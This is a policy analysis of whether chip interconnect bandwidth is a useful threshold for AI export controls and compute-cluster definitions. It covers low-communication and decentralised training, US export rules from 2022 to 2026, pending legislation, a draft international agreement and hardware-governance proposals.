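Epoch AI did not expect companies to prefer a scattered network of sites. A long network has more points of failure, makes it harder to save the state of a run, and requires permits in many states. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need too much communication for a scattered network. Epoch AI forecast that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and link sites once they needed more than ten gigawatts. The move to linked sites had begun by November 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data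 centers*, reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were developing networking to link clusters across regions.

### The distance to the frontier

Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model and the largest training run known at the time, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³, about a thousandth of that and about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training total, counting six operations per active parameter per token. If computation at the frontier kept growing about fivefold a year, as it had been, the largest runs of mid-2026 used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, some 5,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

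The gap comes mostly from the number of chips. Covenant-72B used at most 160 GPUs at a time, while Anthropic's site at New Carlisle held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s in late 2025.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines whether projects like these could catch up. It covers people and companies who pool their chips over ordinary internet connections, not large companies with private fibre. It concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop them but a shortage of chips probably will, at least this decade.

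INTELLECT-1 reduced its communication only by synchronizing at long intervals and sending eight-bit numbers. Sending four-bit numbers and only a quarter of the values would cut the traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support training a model eight times larger. By the usual rule, such a model trains on eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times the computation.

Training during the exchanges would add a little more. INTELLECT-1 calculated for about five times as long as it communicated, so a larger exchange could have run during the calculation. This spare time shrinks as the model grows, because a bigger model normally gets a bigger cluster, which finishes each interval faster. Epoch AI estimates that a model n times larger takes n times as long to exchange, while the calculation between exchanges gets shorter by a factor of about n to the power 0.7. The two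 times become equal when n is about 2.7, which Epoch AI rounds down to a model twice as large, with four times the computation. Together the steps would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations over connections like INTELLECT-1's.

Nobody has measured the drawbacks of many of these savings in combination or at this scale, and Epoch AI admits that some won't work. Using results from Charles and colleagues, it also estimates that training with eight replicas takes 1.5 times as much computation as training with one to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation by 1.5 again, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much as a centralised run. This is a rough guess, because it extends a trend measured on up to eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many. The batch would also have to be big enough to give each of the 10,000 replicas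 something useful to do.

As for chips, Epoch AI estimated that the computation in decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. To judge whether they could continue, it looked at how many machines other volunteer and decentralised networks had gathered:

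- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, on the scale of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Epoch AI concluded from these examples that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the fast growth could last another three to six years. But at its figure of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Decentralised runs would then reach even the 5,000-fold limit well before 2031, and would still be smaller than frontier runs. Both examples are also generous, because Folding@home peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it was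 studying the virus, and Bitcoin miners are paid. Covenant-72B also tried to attract contributors with payment, in the form of blockchain rewards, but drew about 20 servers at a time.

The starting point may also have been lower than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and round lengths that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make it about 4,000 times slower. A year after the forecast, Covenant-72B is still the largest low-communication run with a known total, and it was already under way when Epoch AI made the forecast. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026.

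However, the forecast depends on volunteers, and a company with several data centres doesn't need to recruit any or have thousands of replicas. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford better links, and that Google and Meta study these methods partly to reuse old hardware and survive failures. This reasoning applies less to a company that cannot buy the best chips or cannot put enough of them in one place.

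Suppose a company divided the 2,048 H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 among eight sites. Each site would have 256 chips, easily enough to hold the model. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, a link of about 4 Gbit/s kept the chips busy on a model of this kind. Charles and colleagues found that using eight replicas raised the loss by about one percent at the largest size they tried. Experiments give some support to each part of this setup, but Covenant-72B, the largest run to combine the parts over real connections, used only about a seventh as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

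## What remains of the case for a chip interconnect threshold

The largest low-communication runs still used fast links inside each group of chips, so a country without chips that have fast links would find it harder to train large models. That alone doesn't make link speed a good basis for export licences. Officials need numerical criteria that sort every chip on the market into those that need a licence and those that don't.

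A threshold works well if officials can measure it, it tracks the capability they want to limit, chip makers can't easily avoid it, and it stays relevant as methods improve. The 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s was easy to measure, but it did worse on the other three criteria, and worst on preventing avoidance.

### Measuring it

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the highest speed a manufacturer advertised. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each covered shipment and confirm the chip's interconnect bandwidth, computing speed and memory.

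The 2026 definition also counts the peripheral bus (PCIe) towards the total, but it leaves out connections to other circuits in the same package. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the traffic between them doesn't count. If officials judged chips by link speed alone, makers could keep more and more traffic out of the total by building bigger packages.

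### What link speed tells officials

When eight H100s split the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, they spend about 87 percent of the time calculating and 13 percent waiting for NVLink. Cutting a chip's computing speed by 1 percent would reduce the work it does by about 0.87 percent, while cutting its link speed by 1 percent would reduce it by about 0.13 percent. Computing speed is therefore a far better guide than link speed to how much training such a chip can do, unless the links are very slow. The chips would spend as long waiting as calculating if the links ran at 70 GB/s each way, about a sixth of the H100's link speed.

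Link speed is more useful for distinguishing data-centre accelerators from gaming graphics cards. The Bureau dropped the link test in 2023, and its new criteria covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, which the old rule would not have covered. The card is sold mainly to gamers, but it calculates fast enough to meet the new criteria.

### The price of getting under the line

Nvidia avoided the 2022 rule by slowing the links on chips it already made, and in the worked example the H800 still did about 86 percent of an H100's training work. A chip needed a licence only if it met both of the rule's conditions, so a maker could avoid the rule by giving up whichever property was easier to give up.

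The 2023 criteria closed that route by using computing speed and performance density. Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*). Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists the main thresholds: a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 5.92.

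The density test stops a maker from getting under the main TPP line of 4,800 by cutting a powerful chip into small ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a density of about 19. If it were cut into four, each piece would have a TPP below 4,000, but its density would still be about 19. A chip exactly at both lines, with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92, has an area of about 810 square millimetres, close to the largest single piece of silicon that factories can make.

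A lower tier of the 2023 rule covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall just below these thresholds. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Since the H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, its density is about 2.9.

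Nvidia had to give up far more computing speed to get under these thresholds than it had to get under the interconnect threshold. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing speed. In the worked example, it would take about six H20s to do the training work of one H100, compared with 1.17 H800s. But the 2023 criteria didn't cover links or memory, so Nvidia kept both fast. The H20 has the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink, more than twice what the H800 had.

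### Uranium and better methods

Nuclear controls use an enrichment threshold that better methods hardly affect. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, most power reactors use 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use around 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. These figures depend on how neutrons behave in uranium. Better design can reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but no software can make reactor fuel explode like a bomb.

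Uranium enrichment thresholds are also imperfect, because a country that stops at 20 percent has already done about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. But a measurement of 60 percent will indicate the same progress toward weapons grade in thirty years as it does today.

How much a chip's link speed matters depends on how much data developers need to send, and they can change that amount. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which made NVLink speed much less important for its purposes. Chips with more memory also reduce the need for fast links, since fewer of them need to share a model.

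Better algorithms also weaken limits on computing speed, because they reduce the number of operations a model needs. But they help the owners of fast and slow chips in about the same proportion, so a chip that is a sixth as fast still does a sixth of the work. A method that cuts traffic between chips narrows the gap between chips with fast links and chips with slow ones, and could close it. This is the main reason to trust a computing limit more than a link limit over ten years. Chip progress favors the link limit, because a fixed link limit holds faster chips back more.

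### Two weaknesses that are easy to confuse

The 600 GB/s threshold failed because a chipmaker could design a chip just below it with only a modest loss of performance. Nvidia's customers needed no new algorithm to train on the A800 and could use the software they already had. The Bureau removed the threshold before Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in November 2023.

Low-communication training is a separate problem that mostly affects other links. DiLoCo and its successors reduce the traffic between replicas, which makes up less than 4 percent of what each chip sends in the 70-billion-parameter example.

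Methods such as DiLoCo seriously weaken any limit on the server network or on connections between sites, where gradient traffic usually travels, but they barely affect a limit on chip-to-chip links. The 2022 rule limited chip-to-chip links, so DiLoCo has not made it obsolete. Methods that split one model over slow connections would weaken such a limit, but the largest model anyone has both trained that way and tested for quality has 8.6 billion parameters.

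### What a much lower limit would do

If the threshold was too easy to stay below, the Bureau could have lowered it, plausibly to the 150 GB/s that the 2022 rule already used in its lower-tier entry, 3A991.p. For the same example of eight chips splitting a 70-billion-parameter model, the table shows how much longer training takes than on the same chip with 900 GB/s of total interconnect bandwidth. It assumes that the chips can use all of their permitted bandwidth for the exchange and can't compute while they wait for it to finish.

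| Link limit, both directions added | Chip that calculates like an H100 | Chip that calculates like an H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 GB/s | 7% longer | 1% longer |
| 400 GB/s | 17% longer | 3% longer |
| 300 GB/s | 27% longer | 5% longer |
| 150 GB/s | 67% longer | 11% longer |
| 50 GB/s | 229% longer | 39% longer |

A 150 GB/s limit would have handicapped a chip as fast as the H100, and it might have hurt DeepSeek even more. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, training V3 used about 50 GB/s each way over the network and about 100 GB/s each way over NVLink. The chips reached the network through PCIe, which counts towards the limit, so the total in both directions was about 300 GB/s. At 150 GB/s, the exchanges among the experts would have taken twice as long. The chips calculated during those exchanges, but the exchanges already took about as long as the calculations, so the run could have taken up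 to twice as long.

Developers of ordinary dense models could have stayed within the limits by using pipeline parallelism alone, with five layers on each of 16 chips. At H100 speed, a chip in the middle of the pipeline would send and receive about 1 GB/s in total, and even the lowest limit in the table is 50 times that. The longer pipeline takes more memory, which makes training more expensive but still feasible.

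The Bureau could not have set the threshold much lower than 150 GB/s without covering chips of all kinds. The H100's PCIe connector carries 128 GB/s across both directions, and the next generation of PCIe doubles that. A chip with only a standard connector would then exceed the threshold, so link speed would no longer distinguish AI accelerators from other chips.

The table's right-hand column shows that link limits make little difference to training on a chip as slow as the H20, because the chip produces data so slowly that even a poor link can keep up. This matters for current policy because a government that already restricts computing speed to that level gains very little more control over training by restricting links as well.

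### Where fast links still matter

The case for considering chip interconnects is stronger for running models (inference) than for training them. Low-communication training methods have no equivalent for inference, because a model generating an answer has no replicas to synchronise and can't start on the next token until the current one has passed through every layer.

A slow interconnect delays the output of large mixture-of-experts models. The 6 MB exchange in DeepSeek's example takes 121 microseconds per layer over a 400 Gbit/s network port and would take about 13 microseconds over the H20's NVLink. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, so moving data adds about 7 milliseconds per token over the network and 0.8 milliseconds over NVLink. For a 10,000-token answer, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, the difference is a little over a minute.

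The H20 is well suited to running large trained models for users. Eight of them have 768 GB of memory, enough to store DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at one byte each, so a single server can run the whole model over NVLink. Eight H800s have only 640 GB, which is too little. A company with slower links can keep its chips busy by working on other users' requests while data moves between chips, so slow links delay each user's answer more than they reduce the total number of answers.

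Running models is now also part of developing them. IFP points out that developers run models to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A rule designed in 2022 around the main training run therefore misses a growing share of what officials might want to limit.

Scientific supercomputing is another good reason to care about interconnect speed. A simulation of weather or of an explosion divides space into cells, and each chip needs the latest values from neighbouring cells at every time step. The chips can't each run a hundred steps alone and then average their results, as they can in low-communication training. The 2022 rule was partly about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, so these simulations were a real concern. But most of them also need fast 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia cut almost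 entirely from the H800, and a limit on 64-bit speed would control this work more directly.

### The April 2025 letters

Interconnect bandwidth returned to American chip controls in April 2025, this time through private letters. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that on April 9 the government had informed the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

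According to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), the Bureau appears to have used "is informed" letters. Such a letter creates a licence requirement for one company by telling it about a risk the Bureau considers unacceptable, and the Bureau doesn't have to publish a rule first. AMD received similar instructions for its MI308 chip and expected charges of up to $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and its quarterly results (2025) put the orders it could no longer ship at $2.5 billion.

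The exact thresholds became public through Intel, which told Chinese customers that its chips would need a licence if they reached 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. Nvidia's filing gives no numbers. The Financial Times reported Intel's figures, and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) repeated them.

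These numbers show that memory was the main target. The H20's memory runs at about 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times the memory limit. Its links total about 1,028 GB/s (900 for NVLink and 128 for PCIe), slightly under the interconnect limit of 1,100 GB/s. The interconnect limit alone would not have covered the H20, or the H100, which has the same links. This does not quite match Nvidia's description of a threshold at the H20's own interconnect speed, but the government may have rounded up or counted the links differently.

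The 1,100 GB/s interconnect threshold hardly matters alone. A chip that reached it without crossing either of the other two thresholds would need memory bandwidth below 600 GB/s, less than half that of the first A100, and nobody is likely to build an AI accelerator like that. The combined threshold matters more, because it limits a chip with memory bandwidth just under 1,400 GB/s to about 300 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, half the 2022 interconnect limit. It probably also stops chipmakers from shifting traffic between memory and interconnect to stay under the separate thresholds, since a chip can use its links to read memory attached to a different chip.

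The letters also changed the test so that a chip needed a licence if it crossed any one of the thresholds. A maker could no longer escape the controls just by slowing a chip's links. With this wording, a link threshold can only add chips to the controlled list.

Memory bandwidth was a sensible choice because, to produce each new token of text, the chips must read every parameter they use from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes 70 GB, so an H100, with memory running at about 3,350 GB/s, can read it about 48 times a second. An H20 can read it 57 times a second, or 19 percent more often. IFP cites an estimate that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at running models, which suggests that memory speed accounts for nearly all of the advantage.

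The supercomputer argument overstates the H20's speed, but its conclusion is probably right. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the legal threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits, while Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million. It assumed 74 trillion operations per second per chip, which is the H20's speed in TF32, a format that keeps only 19 of the 32 bits. At full 32-bit precision the H20 reaches 44 trillion, so the threshold takes about 4,500 chips. Companies that bought 1.3 million would still have had to split them among nearly 300 clusters to keep each one below the threshold.

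The restriction did not last in its original form. From August 2025 the government granted licences for some H20 sales to particular Chinese customers.

### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy on licences to export much more powerful chips to China. It had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, with more and faster memory, and it keeps the full 900 GB/s of NVLink.

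Interconnect bandwidth plays almost no part in the licensing decision. Exporters must report a chip's bandwidth and have a laboratory confirm it, but the Bureau set no maximum and did not explain why. A Chinese company with a licence could therefore buy a chip with 2.25 times the NVLink speed of the H800, a chip the Bureau banned in 2023.

The new policy relies instead on conditions about quantity and use. For each product, exporters may send China at most half the computing capacity, measured in TPP, that they have shipped to American customers. They must certify that the exports won't delay American orders, and the buyer must check who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia received licences for small numbers of H200s from February 2026.

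The Bureau again set its limit to fit products on sale, as it had with the A100 in 2022. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit of 21,000. A 25 percent tariff on certain chips, announced at about the same time, is even more closely tailored to specific products. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, one of its two categories covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, a narrow range that includes the H200. The tariff's definition doesn't include link speed either.

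### Bills that bring link speed back

Members of Congress have been more interested in interconnects than the Bureau has. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a rolling threshold based on TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. Officials would reset it each year using intelligence assessments of the chips China can make for itself. Yearly updates are a reasonable way to keep thresholds meaningful, although they wouldn't help if interconnect speed stopped mattering for training altogether.

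The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, passed the Senate in 2025 but did not become law. The Senate Banking Committee's *GAIN AI Bill Text* defines an advanced chip partly by the same three figures that Intel had given its customers: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 for interconnect and 1,700 for the two combined. Intel's account of the letters was therefore probably accurate.

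The same figures appear in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced on April 30, 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. The bill creates two classes of chip. A "covered" chip crosses any of several thresholds for TPP, performance density or bandwidth, including 1,100 GB/s for interconnect. The Commerce Department would need to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing one for China and certify that the sale would not harm national security. A "restricted" chip has a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a very high performance density, with lower limits for chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, and bandwidth is not a criterion for this class.

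Under the bill, a chip like the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory and links, would be covered but not restricted. The bill exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, as well as ordinary processors such as CPUs. A rule that can control a chip for its fast links alone needs some exemption of this kind, because many chips unrelated to AI move a lot of data.

The bill may soon become law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The chip bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Under the text that Banks introduced in April, the Commerce Department could not change the bandwidth figures until two years after it had sent Congress a strategy for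 competing with China in AI.

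## Link-speed limits on clusters and groups of chips

Export rules classify chips one at a time, but what a buyer can train depends on how many chips the buyer brings together. Since 2023, officials and researchers have therefore also put link speeds into definitions of a cluster. The 2022 chip rule used link speed as a proxy for how useful a chip was for training, while a cluster definition uses it to help decide which chips to count together. If a building holds 50,000 accelerators, a fast network joining all the servers suggests that the chips can all work on one model, rather than being split into many small, unconnected groups.

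### The 2023 order and the rule proposed under it

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order left the exact definition of such a cluster to the department but supplied an interim one. It covered machines in one data centre that were "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a path runs between them through other machines.

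The order did not specify how many bits each operation should use, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, or 50,000 at 8 bits, where the chip is about twice as fast. A cluster at the threshold running at full speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the order required developers to report a model.

A cluster had to meet all the conditions, but the network condition probably excluded very little. A100 servers already had 200 Gbit/s ports in 2020, and H100 servers had 400 Gbit/s ports. The condition would mainly have excluded a building full of accelerators that the owner had never connected into one system.

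The order used the same description in a provision that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre. The drafters evidently assumed that a run of that size would take place in one data centre.

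In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months. The Bureau argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the defence industry would come to depend on advanced AI models, so the government needed to know which American companies were developing them or had the hardware to do so.

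The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the link speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). The definition quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also omits the phrase about a single data centre. Two sites joined by fast enough fibre could therefore have counted as one cluster. The network between Microsoft's AI data centres runs at up to 400 terabits per second, more than 1,000 times the speed the proposal required.

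The quoted wording doesn't specify whether 300 Gbit/s refers to one port, one server or the whole network. An A100 server with a 200 Gbit/s port for each of its eight chips would be below the threshold if it applies to each port, but well above it, at 1,600 Gbit/s, if it applies to the server. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out.

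### A draft treaty that treats slow links differently

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed definition of a cluster. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Member countries would have to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspectors, and update a register of the chips and their interconnects every 90 days.

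A covered cluster is a group of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. That means more than 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or more than 1,280 GB. The definition treats chips as networked in any of three cases:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Someone has networked them to run workloads together.

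Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore count as a covered cluster even if no cable connects them. The link-speed test matters only for chips in different places.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the test would not affect ordinary people. They chose 16 H100s partly because a set cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. The number also fits the limits on training, since 16 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

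The executive order joined its conditions with "and", so a cluster with slow links fell outside the definition. The draft agreement joins them with "or", so chips that work together count however slow their links are. The speed test is still useful for proving the easy cases, because an inspector can look up a cable's capacity. Showing that chips in two cities worked on the same model takes evidence about how the owners used them.

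The draft also lets the agreement's technical body limit the bandwidth between declared chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues base this on the claim that, with 2025's algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth than running models. That is true of ordinary training across many servers, but much less true of low-communication training, in which each replica can sit inside one server and rarely exchange data with the others. Large mixture-of-experts models also need fast links to answer users quickly, so a limit tight enough to obstruct training could obstruct running existing models too.

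### Why low-communication training weakens these definitions

Unlike the 2022 chip rule, cluster definitions measure the links between servers and between sites, which carry the traffic that DiLoCo reduces.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, two replicas that synchronise at every step exchange an average of 112 Gbit/s each way. This is slightly above the executive order's 100 Gbit/s threshold, so in 2023 that threshold was a reasonable guide to whether two groups of chips could train such a model together. If the replicas synchronise only every 100 steps and send four-bit numbers, the average falls to about 0.28 Gbit/s, roughly 1/90 of the draft agreement's 25 Gbit/s.

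Lowering the threshold would not fix the test. At 0.2 Gbit/s, many homes and offices would count as parts of one cluster, and the test would no longer separate AI training from ordinary internet use.

Low-communication training weakens rules with small size thresholds the most, because governments can't easily find small sites by other means and so rely more on the definition of a cluster. The executive order was concerned with sites holding at least 50,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites a fifth that size from their buildings and power use, however their chips are linked.

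The draft agreement tries to address the problem by restricting research, including work on distributed or decentralised training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no alternative here. The restriction makes sense within their plan, since a link threshold becomes outdated when training methods change. However, DiLoCo had been public for two years when they published the draft, and open-source versions existed. A ban could slow further improvements, but the known methods would remain available.

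### Fixed sets of chips

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed building link-speed limits into the chips. In their "fixed set" design, chips would communicate at high speed only with pre-authorised partners, and slowly with everything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this idea and 19 other hardware measures. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists selling chips in fixed sets as a possible export condition.

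A buyer could then use a server normally but could not join thousands of servers into one training cluster. The 2022 rule had no such limit on the size of a group.

A government would have to choose a speed limit for traffic leaving the group. Ansari reports a proposed limit of less than 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s), which originated in a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment. Its effect depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. If each of 16 A100s could send 1 GB/s, together they could send 16 GB/s, more than the average of 14 GB/s that ordinary data parallelism requires in the 70-billion-parameter example. If the whole group were limited to 1 GB/s, sending the 140 GB of gradients would take 140 seconds for every ten seconds of calculation, making ordinary training across groups impractical.

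Even the stricter version would not stop low-communication training, since Google's links between regions were slower than 8 Gbit/s and most of the training runs over the internet used less than that. A limit that did stop it would have to be below the speed of many home connections, and other work would suffer before the limit got that low. Loading DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of parameters onto a server takes about 11 minutes at 8 Gbit/s but 15 hours at 0.1 Gbit/s. A weather simulation spread over several groups would become impractical well before the limit reached 0.1 Gbit/s. According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

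Limiting the size of the group is more promising, because it caps the size of the model that one group can hold. Training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model alone, so eight H100s, with 640 GB, can train a model of about 32 to 80 billion parameters. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips has about 20,700 GB, enough for 1 to 2.6 trillion parameters. A limit on the number of chips would therefore loosen with every new generation, so the government would have to limit the group's total memory and computing speed instead.

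For now, such a cap would make it hard to train very large models, because developers would have to split each model between groups of chips over slow links. This method is unproven for large models. The cap would become less effective if the method improved.

No chip has this feature yet. NVLink already provides the fast connections inside a group, but nothing enforces the slow connections outside it. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, meaning there is no clear route to a working version. Ansari rates limits on the equipment around the chips two grades higher, meaning they need engineering but no new research.

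### Does distributed training undermine other controls?

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and nobody has overall control. Google's regional run is an example of distributed training. Covenant-72B comes close to decentralised training, although its organisers set the rules and adjusted the learning rate.

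Governments can find a company that trains across several sites and order it to stop, but a fully decentralised network might have no one to receive such an order. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training mainly to help leading companies get around limits on electricity supply. They also worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among cloud companies to avoid oversight. The name comes from splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Compute structuring would be hard to detect unless the cloud companies shared information.

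They nonetheless conclude that export controls remain relevant. Low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power, but doesn't reduce how much they need. The leading companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover, and will still have far more chips. Training runs over the internet are still far smaller than those at the frontier, which supports this conclusion.

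This argument supports controlling the quantity and speed of chips, but it doesn't justify thresholds based on the links between sites. Kryś and colleagues accept that some kinds of interconnect may now matter much less. They suggest that export controls might instead target networking inside a server, along with memory bandwidth and delay. Links inside a server are the right ones to limit, but doing so adds little where a government already restricts computing speed tightly.

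Ansari is more pessimistic about the long run. If distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by their physical size. The hardware measures that might replace this kind of detection, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips, still need years of development. Physical inspections and cloud companies' existing records are available now, but inspections take a lot of labour and each company's records cover only its own customers.

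According to Ansari, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller sees AI computing as simply a form of distributed computing, so a government would have to control all the infrastructure that distributed computing runs on to regulate it in general. Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. Ansari considers Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature.

Mueller's point is persuasive against rules that identify AI training by how machines are connected, because email servers, banks and scientific computers also exchange data over networks. It is weaker against controls on the chips themselves. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made the most advanced chips (below 14 nanometres, in the industry's naming), and AI accelerators are expensive, specialised products. A government can control their sale without controlling networks in general, at least while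 manufacturing remains so concentrated.

### Adding up chips, memory and performance

The main alternative to limiting link speed is to limit the total capacity of a group of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study from the institute behind the draft agreement, finds that distributed training could seriously weaken rules about clusters. It recommends thresholds for clusters' computing power and memory, among other countermeasures.

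Memory belongs in the total because it limits the size of the model that a group can train without exchanging data with other groups. Under the draft agreement's computing threshold alone, a covered cluster would need 107 H20s, because the H20 calculates slowly. But each H20 has 96 GB of memory, so 14 are enough to pass the memory threshold.

The American government adopted a total of this kind in November 2026. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries that they can't legally import, and the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors (2026)* extends the licence requirement to data centres that supply them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau reviews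 applications case by case. It wants to prevent these companies from using enough computing power to train or run advanced models, so the rule, unlike the 2022 threshold, explicitly addresses running models as well as training them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of computing speed that the chip rules use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s, or about 37 percent of the computing speed of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. It applies only to the capacity that the data centre provides to those companies, so a much larger data centre can serve other customers freely.

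The total covers either one data centre or several "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they pool resources, spread work among themselves and copy each other's data as if they were one. The test is based on what the sites do together and sets no minimum link speed. The description fits how cloud companies normally run several sites, and officials will have to decide how it applies to sites that share only a training run. The firm considers the method of adding up sites a key issue for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

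The table compares the definitions. The H100 figures for the first two rows depend on whether the operations have 8 or 16 bits.

| Definition | Threshold in H100s | Link speed | When separate sites count together |
|---|---|---|---|
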